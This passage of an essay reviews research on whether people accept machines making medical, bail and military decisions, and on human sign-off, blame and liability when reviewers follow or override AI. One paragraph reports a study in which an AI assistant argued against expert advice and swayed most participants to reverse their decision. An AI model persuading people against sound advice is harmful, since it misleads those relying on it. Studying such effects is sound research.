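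*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative US sample that varied the degree of machine autonomy. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This fits less well with the idea that people generally expect autonomous weapons to make more mistakes. Interpersonal trust fell as autonomy increased, which suggests that people find the machine lacking in something besides accuracy.

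The public probably contains both kinds of objector. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on moral conviction and on whether the person is concerned about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Many people may have no settled view. In a US poll for the think tank ITIF (2026), 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on military uses of Anthropic's AI.

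These experiments compare a human who picks the target with a machine that picks it. None of them includes a machine that proposes a target for a human to approve. They do suggest that many people who now want a colonel to review strikes might change their minds if his reviews made the strikes less accurate, for instance because he overruled the software when it was right.

### Why people want a human involved

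In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported autonomous weapons and had them explain why in their own words. A majority were opposed, and military personnel and veterans were more opposed than civilians. Good Authority, a political science site, published Carpenter's analysis of the explanations.

Opponents repeatedly wrote that a human must stay in the loop. "Humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" were three of the four most common themes in their answers. They described judgement and empathy as uniquely human, and one wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Some worried about accountability, because nobody would have to watch the damage. Others raised practical dangers such as hacking, malfunctions or a future tyrant turning the weapons on Americans. Some gave little reason beyond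 disgust or fear. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and almost nobody suggested that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do.

Carpenter takes these answers as evidence of real moral reasoning. Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) criticizes an experiment in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that opposition weakens when autonomous weapons are more useful than the alternatives. In his reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz is more cautious about such answers, pointing out that people find moral attitudes hard to put into words and that somebody who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

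The reasons people give also depend on what they have just read. When the Nigerian scenario included no risk figures, most people who chose the piloted drone wrote about mistakes, such as a program failing to tell civilians from insurgents. Fewer wrote that killing should be a human decision or that computers lack compassion. But they had just read a warning about misidentified civilians, whereas Carpenter's participants answered a general question about policy. Neither set of answers reliably shows which reason matters more to people.

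Both sets suggest what people expect the human to contribute. A colonel can exercise conscience or compassion, or check the target again, only if he has time to consider the man on the screen and is free to refuse the strike. Somebody who wants killing done "by human hands", as one participant put it, might accept a signature alone. In the bail and sentencing experiments, people rated a judge's brief review about as fair as a thorough one, even though many presumably wanted a judge for similar reasons. If people reacted the same way to missile strikes, an army could satisfy the public with an approval too hasty to provide the judgement people say they want.

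## Presenting the machine as an expert or as compassionate

A hospital could let HealthComp decide about Jason's operation without adding a human, and try to change what people think of HealthComp instead. Bigman and Gray tried two ways of doing this. They told people the computer's success rate, to address worries about mistakes, and gave it an emotional voice, to address the objection that machines can't feel.

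### Choosing between a doctor and a better machine

In the first part of Study 9, 201 people chose whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide. One group read that both had a success rate of 75%. The other read that Dr. Jones succeeded 75% of the time and HealthComp 95%. Only 7% of the first group chose HealthComp, compared with 72% of the second.

As in the drone experiment set in Nigeria, a large minority rejected the machine even when it performed better. 28% chose Dr. Jones, whose decisions went wrong five times as often as the computer's. Some may not have believed the figures, but others probably didn't want a machine to decide, however well it performed.

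Bigman and Gray call this part "within-subject", which normally means that every participant goes through every condition. Here, each participant saw both deciders but only one pair of success rates, so the jump from 7% to 72% is a difference between two groups. This doesn't weaken the result, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups.

### Rating one decider alone

In the second part, each participant read about only one decider. Everyone read that doctors' decisions succeed 75% of the time on average, and then that either Dr. Jones or HealthComp had been making such decisions at the hospital for three years, with a success rate of 75% or 95%. After Bigman and Gray excluded people who failed the comprehension questions, 409 participants remained. They rated how permissible it was for this decider to decide, on the usual scale from 1 to 5.

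This time the success rate made no reliable difference. Averaged across the two success rates, HealthComp scored 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94. Even the expert HealthComp (2.63) scored slightly lower than a Dr. Jones of average ability (2.94). That difference could be due to chance (p = .067), but if people cared mainly about results, the expert computer should have scored clearly higher.

The paper misprints the size of the overall difference between doctor and computer. It gives a partial eta squared of 0.34, which would mean that the identity of the decider accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings, once the other factors in the design are set aside. But the reported test statistic, F(1, 405) = 14.36, implies a value one tenth as large:

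$$\text{partial } \eta^2 = \frac{F \times df_1}{F \times df_1 + df_2} = \frac{14.36 \times 1}{14.36 \times 1 + 405} \approx 0.034$$

The decider therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation. The aversion is still statistically clear in this study, but much weaker than the printed figure suggests.

The failure to detect an effect of expertise is also less conclusive than it looks. If the groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that HealthComp scored around 2.35 with a 75% success rate. Expertise would then have raised HealthComp's score by nearly 0.3 points and Dr. Jones's by almost nothing, narrowing the gap between them from about 0.6 points to 0.3. With roughly 100 people per group, a study would fail to detect a real gain of 0.3 points more than half the time. So a better success rate may have helped HealthComp a little, but much less than it did when people saw both deciders.

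### Why seeing both options matters

Bigman and Gray attribute the contrast to the difference between joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, and separate evaluation, where they see only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) show in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that switching between the two can reverse people's preferences.

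In one example, people said how much they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had a grade average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, about $33,200 against $31,200. When people saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more, $32,700 against $26,800.

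Hsee and colleagues call their explanation the evaluability hypothesis. Most people can't tell whether 70 KY programs is a lot without a comparison, but they can tell that 4.9 out of 5 is a good grade. Information that is hard to judge by itself therefore has little effect in separate evaluation and much more in joint evaluation.

This doesn't fit Study 9 very well, because a success rate of 95% is not hard to judge. People know that the scale stops at 100%, and the text gave the average for doctors. Hsee and colleagues argue that knowing the average is often enough. If people know that the average score on an admissions test is 600, they should think better of an applicant with 610 than of one with 590, even if they see only one of them. Participants in Study 9 should therefore have recognised 95% as good and 75% as ordinary. Perhaps they did, but didn't think that being good at the job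 gave a computer the right to do it.

The question also changed between the two parts. People who saw both deciders had to choose between them, while people who saw only one rated how permissible its role was. Someone could prefer HealthComp to a doctor who fails five times as often and still think computers should be forbidden from making such decisions. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to show people both deciders and ask them to rate how permissible each one's role was.

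Whichever explanation is right, a patient's situation is usually closer to the second part of Study 9. The hospital tells her that its computer succeeds in 95% of cases, and she has no particular doctor's published success rate to compare it with. She may have her own doctor in mind, and Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum. A hospital could move her towards the joint end by printing both success rates on the consent form, but it would have to know its doctors' success rate and be willing to disclose that it is lower than the computer's.

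### Claims of accuracy in other experiments

Bigman and Gray cite *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) for a finding similar to the jump from 7% to 72%, but the resemblance is loose. Kramer and colleagues studied kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors because their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Somebody has to choose which patients take part in each round. In two experiments, 177 people said whether they would prefer humans or computers to make this choice, read an article about the exchanges and then answered again.

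The article had four versions. One added that computers are believed to achieve higher success rates than humans, another that some exchanges already use computers, a third included both sentences, and a fourth included neither. Across all versions, preferences moved towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. The shift was clear in the version with both sentences. It fell just short of significance with the success claim alone (p = .062), but was significant with neither sentence. Each version had only about 44 readers, so the ranking of their effects isn't reliable. The success claim was also a weak endorsement, because it was worded as "it is believed".

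Kramer and colleagues suspected that readers who hear only that computers do better might wonder why nobody is using them. In a follow-up, 154 people considered all three kinds of evidence in turn, and the success claim now had a clear effect. When people imagined hearing only that exchanges already use computers, they moved 0.78 points towards computers, but when they also imagined hearing that there was not enough data to compare computers with humans, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. People seem to take the use of a machine as a sign that it works, unless they are told that there is not enough data to tell.

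In three earlier surveys of about 100 people each, Kramer and colleagues also told participants whether a human could override the computer. The possibility of an override made no significant difference to whether participants preferred computers or humans across 18 kinds of decision. This counts against the idea that a human veto will reassure the public, though surveys this small could have missed a modest effect.

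Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, reported in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 US adults to imagine having symptoms of either leukaemia or sleep apnoea. In the scenario, their family doctor offers a choice between Dr. Williams, a human specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where a nurse takes the samples and an AI does all the analysis. After weighting to match the US population, 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

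In half of the versions, the family doctor added that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians. This raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 48% (95% confidence interval 24% to 77%). If 45 people in 100 would choose the AI without this assurance, about 55 would with it. The suspected illness, leukaemia or sleep apnoea, made no significant difference to how often people chose the AI.

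An increase of 10 in 100 is far smaller than the jump in Study 9, even though participants in both experiments chose between two options. The wording may explain the difference. Study 9 gave large figures, whereas the family doctor in Robertson and colleagues' experiment said only that the AI was more accurate. Every version of their experiment also mentioned that the AI improves with each of the tens of thousands of cases it sees, so even people who didn't read the accuracy claim had a reason to think well of it. There was also less aversion to overcome than in a story about whether to risk a child's life, since almost half of people chose the AI clinic.

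People don't always prefer a machine to a human when they compare the two side by side, even if the machine is better. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, an exploratory study from 2025, patients at a consultation about surgery preferred a physician to an AI that gives much better information. But the AI was described as coming without human contact, so these patients may have been choosing that contact rather than rejecting the machine's expertise.

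### Giving the machine a voice with feeling

In Study 8, Bigman and Gray addressed the objection that HealthComp lacks a mind by trying to make it seem able to feel. They told 240 people that HealthComp would decide about Jason's operation and then played them a recording of it speaking. HealthComp either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or claimed in an expressive voice to experience them.

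The expressive voice raised participants' ratings of HealthComp's capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility ratings rose only slightly, from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the voice into separate routes, suggests that two effects cancelled out. The expressive voice made HealthComp seem more capable of both thinking and feeling, and participants who saw more of either also found it more permissible for HealthComp to decide. But if two participants saw the same amount of mind in HealthComp, the one who had heard the expressive voice tended to rate it as less permissible. The three estimates add up as follows:

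$$\underbrace{0.16}_{\text{seems to think}} + \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{seems to feel}} - \underbrace{0.21}_{\text{everything else}} = 0.07$$

In their other studies, Bigman and Gray coded the two conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference between groups is twice the estimate. Doubling 0.07 gives 0.14, the difference between 2.43 and 2.29.

They suggest that the negative part is the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine seems almost human. This is plausible, but they don't report measuring unease. Participants may instead have thought that a computer claiming to have feelings was lying, or that the hospital was trying to manipulate them.

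The cancelling may also be partly an artefact of the analysis. Bigman and Gray assigned the voices at random, but not how much mind each participant saw in HealthComp. Somebody who likes computers might see more mind in HealthComp and also find it more acceptable, without one causing the other. That would inflate the two positive estimates. Because the total is fixed at 0.07, the remaining estimate would then have to be more negative, even if the voice disturbed nobody.

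The simplest problem is that the voice wasn't very convincing. The machine still scored only 1.95 for the capacity to feel, while Dr. Jones scored 4.03 in the successful-surgery study. Later attempts haven't done much better. In the 2024 experiment *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describing an AI as having a mind raised its score for feeling from 1.23 to 2.21. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which participants rated 14 AI systems, found that people still credit AI with little capacity to feel. So nobody has really tested how people would react to a machine they believed was compassionate.

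A pleasant manner and apparent competence may both improve a machine's moral standing. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people about chatbots that give moral advice. Those who found the chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also thought them better able to tell right from wrong. But the survey did not vary how likeable or intelligent the chatbots seemed, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may simply rate it highly on everything.

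*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied the tone of an AI assistant. First, 407 people decided whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. They then talked to the assistant, which argued against the experts. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. By itself, this made the assistant less persuasive, but it had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. In every version, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

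A hospital could also let a human supply the compassion. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, some participants were told that a trained counsellor at the AI clinic would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient's views on their healthcare. This raised the odds of choosing the clinic by 27%. The AI still made the diagnosis, so this arrangement differs from an advisory role, in which a human decides. A promise that the AI would tailor its advice to 36 of the patient's measurements and attributes had no significant effect.

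### An expert that only advises

A hospital could combine the remedies by keeping Dr. Jones in charge and telling patients that her computer is an expert. Robertson and colleagues' study is again the closest test. In half of their versions, the family doctor promised to explain the results and to incorporate them into "my ultimate opinion on what we should do next", while in the other half the diagnosis and instructions arrived as an electronic message. The researchers expected the promise to make the AI clinic more popular, but it had no significant effect.

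This doesn't show that patients are indifferent to a doctor's final say. The doctor made the same promise about results from "either clinic", so the promise improved both the human specialist's offer and the AI's. The main analysis also estimated each feature's effect separately, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy claim worked better when a doctor would have the final say.

Participants in experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues worried that a machine's diagnosis would be worse than a doctor's, and that a wrong diagnosis from the machine would mislead the doctor. Presenting the machine as an expert, with proof that it is accurate, might ease the first worry. But if this also makes the doctor less inclined to question the machine, it gives patients more reason for the second.

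Some evidence suggests that people defer more to an adviser with a reputation for competence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people would rely more on an adviser with more testing and training, and they report that describing the adviser as highly competent or less competent affected people's answers, whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

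Professional training may limit over-reliance on the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US military cadets at West Point and found them less prone to over-reliance than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

The evidence about doctors is indirect. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians who trust AI more are consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, and that wrong recommendations make their decisions substantially worse. If calling the machine an expert makes doctors trust it more, they will probably follow more of its advice, both good and bad.

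But people may already defer to a machine without being told it is an expert. Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. An expert label can't add much when people already defer that strongly.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) suggests that saying nothing about an AI's accuracy can be worse than stating it. In its experiment, 175 university students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled each of 60 samples as positive or negative and got 10 wrong, all with the same mix of colours. The students could see the cells for themselves, so they could have ignored the label.

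| What students read about the AI's accuracy | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Students' estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 22% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 35% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 27% |

The second and third statements give the same information, and neither increased deference. The only clear difference was between students who read about the 20% of errors and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading samples. Vicente and Matute found that the uninformed students increasingly followed the AI's bad advice as the task went on, while the warned students stayed cautious.

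People who hear nothing about a system's accuracy may assume that somebody has already tested it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study of physicians, suggests that its participants may have done so, since they were not told whether the AI was validated or still experimental. Hearing that the system was 80% accurate may therefore have lowered the students' expectations. A hospital that advertises 95% accuracy, or an AI that outperforms specialists, might well raise them.

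Telling patients that the machine is an expert could also put pressure on the doctor. In a 2025 experiment, *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants thought worse of radiologists who found less than the AI and recommended less testing, but not, on average, of those who found more. If patients have read that the computer outperforms specialists, a radiologist who is right to dismiss its finding will have even more trouble convincing them.

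The students' results suggest a way to advertise a machine's accuracy without encouraging so much deference. A hospital could tell its doctors that HealthComp is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. This is equivalent to a 95% success rate, but it reminds doctors to look for errors. Vicente and Matute didn't study whether patients would find HealthComp as acceptable if they were given its error rate instead.

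## Who is held responsible when a human approves a machine's choice

A court can't jail an algorithm and a medical board can't revoke HealthComp's licence, but a judge or doctor who approves a machine's recommendation can explain the decision and face the consequences. This may be why people find human approval reassuring. It would also explain why a judge's brief review seemed about as fair to them as a thorough one, since someone is accountable in both cases.

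Researchers have hardly tested this idea directly. In the drone experiment set in Nigeria, a promise to hold officers accountable made no significant difference, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because no human approved the autonomous drone's targets. A better test would compare two descriptions of the same brief sign-off, only one of which says that the judge must answer for mistakes. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of whom people hold responsible after something goes wrong.

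### One bail decision, followed and overridden

"Responsible" can mean several things. Suppose a court's algorithm wrongly rates John Smith as low risk and recommends releasing him on bail. The judge follows the recommendation, and two weeks later Smith robs a shop and injures the clerk.

Causal responsibility depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a judge releases John on bail after an algorithm mistakenly recommends it, and he commits a robbery, her order is a cause of the robbery because he would have been in jail without it. The algorithm is also a cause if she would have refused bail without its advice, but not if she had already decided to release him.

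Blame also depends on what the judge knew and could have done. If the file described two recent robberies and she didn't open it, she deserves blame. If the file contained nothing alarming, she helped cause the robbery but isn't at fault.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty, and it doesn't always fall on the person who caused the harm or deserves the blame. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the clerk couldn't sue this judge however careless she had been. A doctor who made a comparable mistake could face a malpractice claim.

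Now suppose the judge reads the file, overrides the recommendation and keeps John in jail. The robbery never happens, so there is no harm for anyone to answer for, but nobody finds out that the algorithm was wrong. Outsiders see only that she jailed a man the algorithm had rated safe, so she gets no credit for preventing the robbery. If she had instead released a man it had rated dangerous and he had robbed a shop, everyone would know that she had ignored the warning.

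### Sharing responsibility with a machine

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) measured eight kinds of responsibility in bail cases, including cause, blame and liability. The cases involved 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-assessment program COMPAS had scored. In the first experiment, with 200 US participants, either an AI program or a human adviser made a recommendation to a judge. In the second, with 194 participants, either the AI or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, half with an AI and half with a human, and rated statements such as "The (agent) should justify their advice" from −3 to 3.

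People blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role, whether it advised or decided. They also considered the two similarly responsible for causing the outcome and similarly liable to compensate anyone harmed, though blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all the kinds of responsibility. They rated humans clearly higher on having the authority, the skills, the task and the obligation to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes. People agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and they expected this of the AI almost as much as of the human.

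These answers suggest that when people want a human to sign off on a decision, they may want somebody who is in charge and has a duty to get it right more than somebody to blame. However, in the first experiment Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, not about the judge, who always followed the advice. The results therefore can't show how people divide blame between a judge and an algorithm, or how that changes when the judge overrides the algorithm.

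In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver who either crashed or avoided a crash while the car's AI warning system was either on or off. Participants rated both the driver's and the AI's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Change in the driver's responsibility with the AI on | Change in the AI's responsibility | Who was more responsible with the AI on |
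|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 points | +47 points | The driver, by 68 points |
| No crash | −43 points | +137 points | About equal |

Participants held the driver somewhat less responsible for a crash when the AI was involved, but still assigned the driver most of the responsibility. They gave the AI much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. They did this even though they described the AI as a tool, and their judgments were the same whether the AI spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate.

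In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues described the warning device without mentioning AI and concluded that responsibility was no longer shared. This conclusion is convincing for the device, whose responsibility did not rise when it was on, but less so for the driver, whose responsibility for a crash still fell by 17 points. The main test did not find this drop significant, but the reported confidence interval, from about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. People may hold drivers somewhat less responsible when any warning device is on, whether or not it uses AI.

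### A general and an autonomous weapon

Responsibility can also move towards the human. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Each participant read one of two versions, in which the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system that could make its own decisions.

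In all three countries, people considered the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. They still assigned the AI some responsibility. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. People held General Smith more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The average rating for the general and pilot together hardly changed.

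Kneer and Christen's participants held the general more responsible when he worked with an autonomous system than when he worked with another human, although Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse superiors when they work with such a system. Participants excused him only in the sense that they held him less responsible for the machine's war crime than they held a human pilot for committing the same crime. The paper cites experiments by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person, so the direction of the effect may depend on the situation.

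General Smith ordered an attack on a factory but did not approve the strike on the soldiers. A general who had seen the soldiers on a screen and authorised the strike would probably get much more of the blame, but the experiment didn't test this.

The scenario comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that holding anybody responsible for such a crime would be unjust, because the commander couldn't control the machine and a machine can't suffer punishment. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Another philosopher, John Danaher, warns that people will still want to punish somebody and may choose the wrong target.

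### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that misplaced blame for a failure often falls on the nearest human, an operator who had little power to prevent it, while the technology keeps its good reputation. She names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and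 had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the designers and managers had given the pilots a role that humans perform badly, watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an emergency. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

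The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a more disputed example. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. According to Elish, the software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and, while running, disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

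Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that federal crash investigators had named a failure by Vasquez as the main cause, and that prosecutors accused Vasquez of being distracted by a phone, which Vasquez denied. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. A judge imposed three years of supervised probation. A driver who watches a phone instead of the road deserves some blame even in a badly designed car. But a weaker version of Elish's point still holds, which is that the people who decided to rely on one bored human as the last safeguard also had control over what happened.

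The argument rests on a few chosen accidents and their news coverage, so it can't establish how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. The driving experiment doesn't fit the crumple zone neatly either, because adding an AI made people hold the driver less responsible. But its participants read a short text that stated the machine's role, whereas people reading the news the day after a crash may know only that somebody was at the wheel.

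Vasquez and the Air France pilots were supervising machines that could act without them. A doctor who must approve HealthComp's choice has more formal control than they did, so blaming her will look fairer. But if the hospital gives her thirty seconds per case and reprimands her for delays, she may have as little real control as they did.

Critics of the crumple-zone argument can reply that a reviewer with enough time and authority can fairly be held responsible. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, sets out two usual conditions for accountability: people must know what they are doing and have control over it. A judge who has an hour, the whole file and the freedom to reject the machine's recommendation meets both. If she releases John despite two recent robberies, blaming her isn't scapegoating. Elish also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable,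 since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

The reply is right, but it defends only the thorough reviewer. A judge who has three minutes may deserve some blame for signing what she hasn't read, and the officials who set her timetable deserve some as well. Whether or not a reviewer is thorough, her signature gives the public a named person to hold responsible, so outsiders can't easily tell whether she can properly answer for the decision or is there to absorb the blame.

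### Why agreeing can be safer

A reviewer who expects to be blamed has a reason to be careful. She may also have a reason to agree with the machine, because people judge a mistake more harshly if a machine had advised against it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject an AI system's advice. In March 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions. Each read about a doctor who treats ovarian cancer with either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. An AI system has recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor either follows or rejects the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A lower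 rating means a greater risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
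|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, repeat | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the first row, two doctors give the same standard dose and both harm the patient, but the one who went against the AI scores 1.22 points lower. The gap is also 1.22 points when both doctors give a nonstandard dose. Departing from standard care lowers the score by only 0.68 points. These potential jurors judged going against the AI more harshly than departing from standard care.

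The penalty in the American repeat was 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but a doctor has much less to fear from a penalty of that size. The penalty was even smaller among German adults, and was clear only with the standard dose. All but one of the averages were above the middle of the scale, so most of these doctors had a fair chance of persuading people that they had acted reasonably.

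Neither experiment included a human adviser. When the doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient suffers, the story implies that the AI was right. A doctor who ignored a colleague's correct advice might look just as bad. But software can give an opinion on every patient and leave a record of it, while a busy doctor rarely gets a colleague's opinion that often.

Radiologists face the same problem when they miss an abnormality that software has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. The results suggested that people consider radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that radiologists who miss an abnormality could therefore be worse off than if they had not used AI.

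*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Twenty-one said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. At least 19 therefore felt legally vulnerable overriding the software even though they didn't say they trusted it in such cases. One radiologist wrote that it could "frame" them. The survey doesn't show that any of them changed a diagnosis out of fear.

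The effect on a reviewer's decisions is easy to work out in principle. Let $p$ be the probability, in her judgement, that the machine is right. Let $C_o$ be what it costs her personally to override a machine that turns out to be right, and $C_f$ what it costs her to follow one that turns out to be wrong. If she considers only her own risk, she will override the machine when

$$p \, C_o < (1-p) \, C_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{C_f}{C_o + C_f}$$

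If the penalty for overriding HealthComp when it is right equals the penalty for approving its choice when it is wrong, she overrides it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for overriding a correct machine is three times as large, she does so only when she gives it less than a 25% chance of being right. Suppose she puts the chance at 40%. If either mistake would harm the patient equally, she should override HealthComp, but the larger penalty for a mistaken override makes signing safer for her.

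This reviewer may have read every page of the file, but her review is still nominal in such cases because her own judgement no longer affects the outcome. More time wouldn't help, since she already knows that the machine is probably wrong.

This caution can burden patients. In Penn State's account of a later experiment by Bernstein's group, co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients must then have extra scans and tests. Real doctors care about their patients as well as lawsuits, so the formula exaggerates the effect. Tacconelli and colleagues expect liability to influence doctors mostly indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers.

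Shifting some liability to the manufacturer might weaken the incentive, but radiologists don't seem to expect to escape liability. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Fear of liability can also encourage a more careful review. In the later experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% found a failure to meet the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. These jurors cared about the depth of the review, unlike the people who rated the fairness of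 courts, perhaps because they were judging a doctor after a patient had been seriously harmed.

*Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors more likely saw one reading as too little effort before dismissing a warning. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

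Dismissing an AI's alarm can also be less legally risky for a radiologist if the jury will hear how often the software raises false ones. Penn State reports that, in the group's earlier work, mock jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable when they knew the AI's error rate.

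## How much of the machine's recommendation survives human review

Reviewers who fear liability have a reason to agree with a machine. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they have given up their own judgement, because they might have made the same choices alone.

A high rate of agreement between judges and a tool can be misleading, because judges can agree with it without relying on it. In New York City's bail courts, a statistical tool estimates whether people will return to court and recommends how to release them. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023, the tool recommended release on a simple promise to return in 88% of cases. A judge who never looked at the tool and released everyone on those terms would agree with it 88% of the time.

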